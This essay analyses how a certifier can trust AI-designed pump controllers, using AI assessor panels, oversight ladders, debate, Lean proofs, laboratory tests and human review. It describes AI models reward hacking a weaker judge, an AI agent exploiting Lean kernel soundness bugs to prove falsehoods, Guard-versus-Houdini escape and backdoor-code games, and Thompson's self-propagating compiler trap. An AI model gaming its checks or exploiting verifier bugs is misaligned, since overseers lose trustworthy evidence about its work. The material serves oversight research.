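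All four remedies try to change what the assessor finds hard. The certifier can also look for the hard tasks. If it recognised the 50 hard pump tasks and tested their controllers fully in the laboratory, fewer than one faulty controller would be expected to get past the AI assessor in the other 950. This would require 50 full tests a year instead of 1,000. Finding the hard tasks is partly feasible because difficulty tends to be concentrated in a few places. Students in two states named the same troublesome parts, two of the 15 launch conditions caused most of the AI programs' failures, and extreme inputs made failures overlap more. A certifier could list the kinds of task on which AI designers' controllers have failed in its laboratory, and fully test every new controller of those kinds there. Kinds of task that nobody has yet recognised as hard would still be left to the AI assessor.

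## Does it help to have more AI systems check the AI assessor?

A certifier can have a laboratory handle the kinds of task it knows are hard. For everything else, the cheapest extra check is another AI system. Several AI assessors can examine the same controller and vote, a trusted weaker system can check a stronger one, or two systems can debate the controller in front of a judge.

### Panels of assessors

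According to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided each voter is right more often than not and they err independently. AI models do not err independently, so a panel of them is equivalent to a smaller number of independent voters.

Suppose a panel has *n* assessors, each assessor's error has variance *v*, and any two assessors' errors have correlation *r*. The average of the *n* errors then has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *k* independent errors would have variance *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

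*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The panel is worth *n* votes if *r* is 0 and one vote if *r* is 1. For values of *r* in between, it is worth less than 1/*r* votes, however many assessors are added. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between language models' forecasting errors. At that correlation, three assessors are worth about 1.2 votes, and adding more can't bring the total above 1.3.

Other studies found lower correlations on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges that checked product labels for online shops.

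| Panel | Assessors | Average correlation | Effective votes | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The formula applies when every pair of assessors is about equally correlated, though Kohli got almost the same result with a method that does not need this assumption. A more important limit is that the formula measures the precision of an average, not the chance that the panel's verdict is right. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority was then right in 91.5% of cases, up from 90.0%, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. The average correlation can fall while majority verdicts get worse, if a few assessors develop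 a blind spot of their own.

Majority voting often adds little. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The best three-judge jury in *SLMJury* (2026) was 0.06 points better than the best single judge. The 21-judge panel in *SynthAVE* did outperform each of its members, but a certifier shouldn't expect an improvement without measuring it.

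AI judges also often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes an experiment with Jev, a cheaper type of grading model. When Jev was confident and wrong, a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases.

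A certifier can send a controller to an engineer whenever any assessor reports a fault, rather than follow the majority, because the engineer can check the report. Suppose, as in the example of 1,000 controllers with 100 faulty, that each assessor misses 5% of faults and rejects 10% of sound controllers. Suppose also that both kinds of error have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found.

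| AI assessors | Faulty controllers that all of them pass, if independent | Faulty controllers that all of them pass, at 0.56 | Sound controllers that at least one rejects, at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.9 | 126 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.1 | 147 |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 0.9 | 212 |

The second assessor stops about two more faulty controllers a year but gives engineers 36 more false alarms to investigate. The third stops less than one more and adds over 20 false alarms. These figures come from the beta-binomial model, a standard description of correlated votes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), this model predicted the accuracy of juries drawn from a single AI model to within 2 percentage points. The beta-binomial model may be too optimistic for ten assessors, because if no current AI model can recognise a particular fault, all ten will pass controllers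 that have it.

### Ladders of increasingly capable systems

Some AI safety researchers want to use nested oversight to supervise AI that is more capable than people. People first establish that a modestly capable system is trustworthy. That system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. A certifier would do something similar if it thoroughly tested an AI assessor and then used it to check a more capable replacement.

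Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or control the other, the Houdini. They used the results to rate each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by a public leaderboard.

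A ladder succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step, so its success rate is the product of the Guard's win rates at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier but gives the ladder more places to fail. Suppose a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, both gain a point in the game for each point of general ability, and the system to be overseen is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. In a single step, the Houdini is 200 points ahead and the Guard wins 24% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, the Guard is 400 points ahead at each step and wins it 91% of the time, so the ladder succeeds about 68% of the time. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, extra steps only reduce the chance of success.

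The table gives the team's estimates for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps in each game.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, as one of five villagers, which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malfunction hidden in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
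| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping its developer in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The 51.7% success rate in debates is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Backdoor Code most closely resembles certification, and there the chain of AI checkers fails nine times out of ten.

These rates may be too pessimistic for ordinary design faults, because the Houdinis were trying to win and an AI designer is usually not trying to hide anything. But they may be too optimistic because the team simulated only single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. If each system on the ladder shares a blind spot with the next, a fault can pass all the way up. The models are now old, so the relationship between the Guard's advantage and the best number of steps is more useful than the percentages.

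Distant links matter as much as near ones here, because one failed step lets an untrustworthy system become the next Guard. In a chain of assessors, distant links can matter less.

A certifier might also try the cheaper option of having a second AI system read only the first one's report. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge sees only what the previous one passed on, later judges cannot have more information than earlier ones. The second system could still notice that a report contradicts itself. But if the first assessor never examined how the pump restarts, and its report doesn't mention restarting, the second system can't learn from the report that the controller is faulty there.

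### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI system judges which is right. This is meant to let the judge assess work that would be too hard to do or review alone. An AI designer has to get every part of a controller right, but a critic only has to find one part that is wrong. If the critic claims that the controller ignores the pressure sensor after a restart, the judge only has to check what the controller does after a restart.

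This advantage disappears if a dishonest debater can split an easy question into so many difficult claims that the opponent cannot find the flaw despite knowing there is one. To address this, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the opponent give each claim a probability instead of searching for the flaw. The first debater then has to argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low.

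Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. A manufacturer's safety case is much like consultancy because it argues only for approval. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

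Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both methods with 507 people and several AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft. The team chose people so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is only a little better than chance, while consultancy left it about the same, at 51% before and 49% after.

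AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Increasing a panel from three to seven AI judges didn't significantly improve its accuracy. When copies of one model discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while the reverse was true in panels of different models.

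*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why the results vary. In its experiments, one model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models, where the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected right ones about as often. For a certifier, this would mean a lower miss rate without many more false alarms.

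In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked far less once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. A single round of criticism gave almost all of the benefit. Five combinations are too few to prove a rule, but a certifier can measure both conditions before it uses a debate.

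Weak judges may do better with AI advisers that cooperate than with ones that debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judge did 6.3% better when two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step than when they debated, but the two stronger judges did slightly worse.

Debate could also help when AI designers learn what passes assessment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model judged its solution correct. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But the critic was also learning to win, and without a length limit its criticisms grew longer and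 longer and persuaded the judge on almost every problem, including those the model had solved correctly. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this.

### Can any tower of AI supervisors be enough?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that AI supervisors, however many layers there are, cannot guarantee that a sufficiently general AI system is safe and will stay safe. His argument starts from Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

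The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Suppose a checker could determine, for any controller, whether it shuts the motor off when the outlet is blocked. For any program, we could build a controller that first runs the program and then behaves like a controller known to be good. This controller works if the program finishes, but otherwise never responds to anything. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, which contradicts Turing's result.

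Gumbau Mezquita applies this to AI systems that can carry out any computation and rewrite themselves. No algorithm can always tell in advance whether such a system will still be safe after its next change. A supervisor able to follow everything the system might do has to be just as general, so nobody can be sure in advance that the supervisor will keep working properly either. Adding another supervisor moves the problem up a level, and any finite chain of supervisors leaves the top one uncertified.

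The mathematics is sound as a statement about all programs, but a certifier doesn't have to judge all programs. It can require a proof that a simple checker can verify and refuse any controller that arrives without one, so the checker never has to decide whether an unproved controller is safe. This excludes some safe controllers whose makers could not prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this option and regards losing those designs as necessary for certainty. For pump controllers, that loss looks acceptable.

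Undecidability also concerns a whole class of programs and doesn't make any one of them impossible to verify. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check a single fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though he notes that the search may take impossibly long. A controller with 30 bits of memory has about a billion states, which a computer can examine one by one. A controller with 300 bits has more states than the observable universe has atoms. Engineers therefore need proofs that cover many states at once, and designs simple enough to allow such proofs.

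Gumbau Mezquita's argument about towers also depends on supervisors that rewrite themselves, and a certifier can use a fixed version of its AI assessor. The argument also doesn't rule out weaker claims, such as that an assessor misses at most 5% of faults in a certain class of designs. He replies that a system could pass every test at each stage and still fail just outside the tested cases. This is logically possible, but he constructs such a system on purpose and does not suggest that one is likely to arise by accident. His argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises that enough AI supervisors will guarantee the safety of a constantly changing system.

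### When another layer is worth adding

An added AI system can lower the risk only if it catches faults that would otherwise get through, which requires examining the design itself or running tests on it. A certifier can estimate its value by giving it seeded faults that the first assessor missed. In the panel example, the second assessor catches 95% of all faults but only 42% of those the first one misses. A precise estimate requires many seeded faults. If the first assessor misses 10 of 200 and the second catches 4 of those 10, the 95% interval for the second assessor's catch rate on such faults runs from 12% to 74%.

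Somebody also has to check what the added AI systems report, because a persuasive but mistaken critic can make decisions worse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person should accept an AI system's claim based only on checks the claim has passed, each with a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim. The system's persuasiveness then doesn't affect the decision.

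Adding another AI assessor can even increase the risk if it replaces a better check. Suppose the first AI assessor passes five faulty controllers a year, and engineers who review every pass catch three of them, so two reach customers. The certifier then adds a second AI assessor and, because the two agree on nearly every pass, tells the engineers to stop reviewing. About three faulty controllers a year now reach customers instead of two, each with clean reports from both assessors.

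## Which checks do not depend on trusting an AI system?

A second AI assessor adds little if it tends to miss the same things as the first. Two kinds of check avoid this problem because their results do not depend on who or what made the design. A small program can check a mathematical proof that the pump controller's software meets its specification, and a laboratory can test the finished controller by running it.

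### Proofs that an AI system may write

Checking a formal proof is mechanical, even though finding one is hard. Every step has to follow from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules, so a program can check the steps one at a time. Proof assistants such as Lean leave this to a trusted kernel, a small program that checks finished proofs. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes the rest of Lean as untrusted, and puts its proof-finding software and its library of known mathematics at millions of lines, any of which could contain a bug. If a bug there produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it. Logicians call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built an early proof checker in the late 1960s.

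An AI system can therefore write the proof even if nobody knows how reliable the system is. In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee used the same idea in proof-carrying code, which lets computers safely run programs from strangers. Suppose the pump controller stores its last 16 pressure readings in a table with slots numbered 0 to 15. It puts reading number *t* in the slot whose number is the remainder when *t* is divided by 16.

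1. The certifier publishes a rule that a controller must never read or write outside its table.
2. The manufacturer submits the code with a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. A small program at the certifier works out from the code what has to be true. Here, for every *t*, the remainder after dividing by 16 must lie between 0 and 15.
4. The proof checker confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

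If the AI designer had mistakenly divided by 17, step 3 would have produced a different statement, which is false when *t* is 16. No valid proof of that statement exists, so the certifier would reject the controller. Attaching the old proof wouldn't help, because it proves the original statement.

AI systems now write proofs that no person could read. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and that the proof checker Lean had checked 162 of them. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan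 Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Some mathematicians already treat such a check as a condition for publishing. Buckmaster, for example, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

Verified software is less advanced. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes start-ups that hope to prove in hours or days what takes experts years, and notes that AI is harder to train for this than for mathematics. Category Labs, a blockchain developer, reports in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that formal verification of its own code exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. The company is describing its own work, but the result fits the theory that different methods find different faults.

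### Who checks the kernel?

A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to let the checker accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. People found several in Lean in 2026, often with AI's help.

In July, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way for a malicious program to make Lean's kernel accept any theorem, according to release notes from Lean (2026). The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. A worse fault came to light within days, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old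 copy of Nanoda, a separately written checker.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes extracts from the developers' analysis. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of a definition. Nanoda did inspect it, but had an unrelated bug, which its maintainers had fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. The bogus proof passed both checkers because the part Lean skipped contained an expression that the old version of Nanoda accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied the design of that part of the kernel. Lean's developers produced a fix one hour after the report.

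Lean's August release notes list five soundness faults, including these two. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) adds three more that OpenAI reported after AI systems had attacked the checker, and describes how an OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a falsehood in two different ways. Faults outside the kernel matter too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a bug in a function that cuts up text.

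DeMillo and Lipton conclude that proof checking leaves the regress "unbroken". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read, criticise and reuse its proof. They now add that accepting a Lean proof requires trusting the language model that wrote it, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel.

Part of this is wrong. Nobody has to trust the language model's reasoning, because a bad argument fails the check. DeMillo and Lipton attribute Nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with Lean, but according to Lean's notice, Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. They also point out that OpenAI withdrew or revised several manuscripts because of errors. But Lean had not checked 560 of the 722 manuscripts, and they don't report whether it had checked any of the faulty ones.

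Their concern about volume deserves more weight. A soundness bug does no harm if no proof relies on it, but an AI designer that learns from the kernel's verdicts earns the same reward for exploiting a bug as for proving the theorem. In an earlier example, a designer similarly learned the style of code that its assessor handled worst. Lean's inventor, Leonardo de Moura, expects AI systems trained this way to use every shortcut, according to his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes one such shortcut in Lean versions before 4.20.0, where one command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked.

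Lean's manual recommends a stricter procedure, using a tool called Comparator, for proofs from a source that might cheat, including "unaligned AI". The certifier writes the statement to be proved, for example that a certain number is larger than 37, and leaves the number and the proof blank. The AI system fills in 38 and a proof. Comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, exports it, runs it through the kernel and any external checkers, and confirms that the proved statement is still the one the certifier wrote. Two of the five faults in the August notes got past Comparator when it used only Lean's own kernel. If Comparator also uses a separately written checker, a bogus proof has to exploit bugs in both. The Collatz proof did so, but only against an outdated version of Nanoda.

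So the regress doesn't disappear, but it ends in a few thousand lines of code that people can read, attack and rewrite from scratch.

### The compiler underneath

DeMillo and Lipton are also right that a kernel depends on the software beneath it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the classic warning in 1984, when he described an attack on compilers. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the binary file that a computer runs.

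1. An attacker changes a compiler's source so that, when it translates the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. He changes it again so that, when it translates a compiler, it inserts both changes.
3. He compiles this source, then deletes both changes from it.

A compiler's binary can add a secret password to a login program, and pass this trick on to every new compiler built with it, even when the source code of the compiler and the login program shows nothing wrong. A certifier who read every line of a proof kernel's source code could therefore still be running a kernel that accepts false proofs.

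David Wheeler published a method called diverse double-compiling in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 dissertation. It checks a suspect compiler binary that was supposedly made by compiling the compiler's source code with that same compiler. The tester first compiles the source with a different maker's compiler. The result will not match the suspect binary, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source describes. The tester then uses that result to compile the source again. If the suspect binary is a faithful translation of the source, and compiling always gives the same output for the same input, the new binary will match it bit for bit. If the suspect binary contains Thompson's trap, the two will differ, unless the other compiler carries the same trap.

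The second compiler in Wheeler's method can be slow and have bugs, provided they don't affect this translation. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. The compilers' different origins make a match strong evidence, because the comparison is exact and nobody has to judge whether two answers are similar enough. The method shows only that the binary matches the source, so people still have to find any mistakes in the source.

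### Checkers that verify checkers

Computer scientists can also prove a checker correct. Jared Davis built a prover called Milawa in layers, starting with a simple proof checker and using each layer to verify a more powerful one. Magnus Myreen and Davis then used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove Milawa sound, down to the machine code that runs it. HOL4 could also have a fault, but Milawa would now accept a false theorem only if a fault in HOL4 had hidden one in Milawa.

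No proof assistant can complete this process by itself. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, proved in 1931, states that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would not be evidence of consistency anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent. When researchers verified a checker for the Coq proof assistant inside Coq, they had to assume a property of Coq's logic that implies the logic is consistent.

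*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* concludes that if a formal system is consistent, any safety claim it proves is true, which leaves less to take on trust than it may seem. Logicians use $\Pi_1$ for claims that something never happens, such as "the controller never runs the motor for more than two seconds against a blocked outlet". If that claim is false, some particular run of the controller breaks it, and a finite calculation can demonstrate this. The formal system could carry out that calculation and prove the claim false, so if it had also proved the claim true, it would be inconsistent. The Collatz fault was a mistake in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic, and a certifier has more reason to worry about mistakes like that than about Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

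### What the proof is about

Even a perfect kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) describes the verification of a cryptographic system in Lean and notes that the guarantee applies to the claim as formally defined. If someone has defined multiplication wrongly, the kernel can accept a valid proof of a theorem that does not describe actual multiplication.

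A flawed definition can look right for a long time. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which states that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. The total is 2 for a cube (8 − 12 + 6) but 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame. Mathematicians took about a century to state precisely which solids Euler had meant.

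The risk grows when an AI system also writes the specification. Suppose the AI designer defines a blocked outlet as one with zero flow, then proves that its controller always stops the motor when the outlet is blocked. The kernel accepts the proof. In a real pump, a little water leaks past the blockage, so the flow never reaches zero and the controller keeps the motor running until it burns out.

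In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) proposes grading any verification scheme by where its specification comes from and what a pass guarantees. The pump examples below are invented.

| Level | Source of the condition | Example for the pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | An AI system's own declaration | An AI assessor reports no faults |
| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the text of the task | A script finds a test for every numbered requirement |
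| L2 | Independent facts, such as measurements | The outlet is blocked in the laboratory and the motor stops |
| L3 | One property in a form that a program can always decide | A program examines every possible state and finds none in which the motor runs on |
| L4 | A proof system covering a whole class of properties | A kernel accepts a proof that the code meets a formal specification |
| L5 | Any property at all | Impossible |

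A pass at L2 shows that the cases somebody checked are right. L3 and L4 can also show, within stated limits, that no cases were missed. In one of Yin's experiments, an AI system answered 2 to a mathematical problem whose answers were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that answer but could not show that 0 was missing.

Yin's scheme also applies to each claim separately. If an AI system writes a theorem and a kernel checks the proof, the claim that the theorem is proved is at L4, but the claim that it is the right theorem is at L0. Another AI system's answer doesn't count as an independent fact, since its errors may share a cause with the first system's. For Yin, a chain of vouching can stop at a proof kernel, a definition, or an agreed standard like those for units of measurement.

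This is one author's preprint, and the evidence for the grading is thin. AI raters that applied the scheme without seeing Yin's answers agreed with him only moderately, and no independent human raters have tried it. The experiments are more useful as a warning. Yin built a checker that was right on all 42 of its test cases, then attached it to a language model that split each problem into parts for the checker. In each of three runs, the combination solved 13 to 16 of 20 problems, while the model alone solved all 20. The model often gave the checker the wrong parts.

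Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in an old mailing-list exchange with Schmalz and others that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. AI systems that hunt for soundness bugs weaken his first observation, but the second still holds.

A proof can also be about the right property and still cover only part of the system. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a compression library verified in Lean. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. A Claude agent tested the library with 105 million runs. According to the summary in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the agent found no memory errors in the verified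 code but found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

For a pump, the proof does not cover the motor, the water or the sensor. A proof that the motor stops within two seconds may assume that the sensor reports a change of pressure within 50 milliseconds. If a cold sensor takes three seconds, the motor burns out even though the proof is valid.

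### What physical tests can reach

A laboratory test that blocks the outlet includes all of these parts, whether or not the specification mentions them. The result doesn't depend on what any AI system has learned, but an AI system can still weaken the test if it chooses what to try. For example, if the same system wrote both the controller and the test plan, both may omit a restart with a cold sensor.

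The larger limit is the number of tests needed. As with seeded faults, if nothing fails in *n* trials, the certifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a controller fails to stop the motor at most once in 10,000 blockages, the laboratory needs about 30,000 blockages without a failure. At a minute each, that takes three weeks. Testing 1,000 controllers with different software this way would occupy one test rig for 57 years. The blockages also have to resemble those that happen in use, because a controller that passes 30,000 warm restarts could still fail on a cold one.

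Statistical testing is impractical for flight controls. Showing a rate below one catastrophic failure per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years, and any change to the software would restart the count. Butler and Finelli concluded from similar calculations that no statistical test can establish such reliability, whether for one program or for several combined.

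Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by asking what a rational engineer should believe after a successful test. Suppose she begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing. A failure rate *λ* now has a weight proportional to e^(−*λt*), and a system with that rate survives another *s* hours with probability e^(−*λs*). Averaging over all the rates gives

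probability of surviving another *s* hours = *t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and about one chance in a thousand of surviving the next million. An engineer who is confident about the next million hours must have been almost as confident before the test began, so her confidence needs support from something other than the test.

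A proof can supply some of that support because it covers every input, and tests can check the proof's assumptions about the physical world. Each of the 1,000 controllers needs its own proof, which an AI system can write, but if they all use the same pressure sensor, one thorough set of tests on that sensor can be used for all of them. The laboratory can only test assumptions that somebody has written down, though, and a proof written for a warm sensor may not list temperature among its assumptions.

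## What can human reviewers still vouch for?

An engineer who has seen pumps fail in winter may notice that a proof's assumptions leave out temperature. Such experience is a reason to keep people in the process, but a person's judgement can end the regress of trust only if it does not rest on an AI system. An engineer who reads the controller's code and finds a fault gives the certifier new evidence, but agreeing with the AI assessor's clean report may add nothing. Whether reviewers add evidence depends largely on what the certifier asks them to do.

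### Writing the requirements

Every other check compares the controller with its requirements, so none of them can establish that the requirements are right. People who install, repair and depend on pumps can judge that without reading code. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes having AI systems write a whole mobile application although he knew neither the programming language nor the platform. He specified what users had to be able to do and why, then tested whether they could do it. When the text on one screen was too small, he explained that people had to take in that screen within a second, a reason the AI systems could apply to later screens. He could question the AI systems' reasons for particular coding choices but couldn't check them. Lumbroso offers this single account of his own work as an illustration, not as controlled evidence.

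A pump requirement such as "Stop the motor within two seconds of a blockage" is also easier to apply if it explains that the windings overheat after three seconds. An engineer who knows this will see that the requirement includes a blockage with a small leak.

The reviewer's role becomes a formality when an AI system drafts the requirements and a person approves the list, because that person sees only the hazards on it. Engineers can avoid this by writing down the hazards they can think of before they look at the AI system's list. This takes a few hours per type of product.

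### Checking what the AI assessor reports

An engineer who reproduces a reported fault on a real pump can vouch for that fault without trusting the AI assessor. But people who supervise automation don't always check. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, leads people to act on wrong outputs (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission).

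Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment on errors of commission, in which people follow wrong automated advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The effect may be smaller in ordinary practice, because tools in clinical use are wrong much less often and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings in the experiment.

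AI reports can also help people substantially. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced reading work by 44%. By contrast, when 50 physicians worked through complicated written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Sánchez suggests that the difference may come from the effort checking takes. A screening tool marks a spot on an image that the radiologist can look at, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also reports that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to verify. A certifier should therefore want its AI assessor to report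 that "the code does not read the pressure sensor for two seconds after a restart", and not just that "restart behaviour is inadequate".

### Reading a file that the AI assessor has cleared

A clean report gives the engineer no particular place to look. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied the same situation in breast screening. Ten experienced readers from Britain's National Health Service judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with an AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it.

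The fall may not be entirely due to the AI system. On 14 other images, which the system had wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% the second time, up from 21%. Both changes would also appear if the readers had simply become more reluctant to report cancer. All of them read without AI first, so the order may also have affected the results.

The result fits much older research. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and found errors of both omission and commission. They also described complacency, which appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. Experts showed both problems, and simple practice did not overcome complacency. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as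 well as individuals. So a certifier gains less than it might expect from having a second engineer sign the same clean report.

Recent experiments with language models are consistent with this. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions one group received, and that group's reasoning scores were significantly lower. Because all the physicians had been trained, the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it didn't stop the errors from lowering scores.

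Warnings seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a trial with 72 trained physicians, the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light that rated each suggestion, and that group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. But three other AI models produced the ratings. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong suggestion.

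### Re-examining a sample

A certifier can avoid much of this by having engineers examine some of the approved controllers without relying on the AI assessor. In the earlier examples, the certifier's files look much the same whether it approved 815 controllers of which 0.6% were faulty or 835 of which 3% were.

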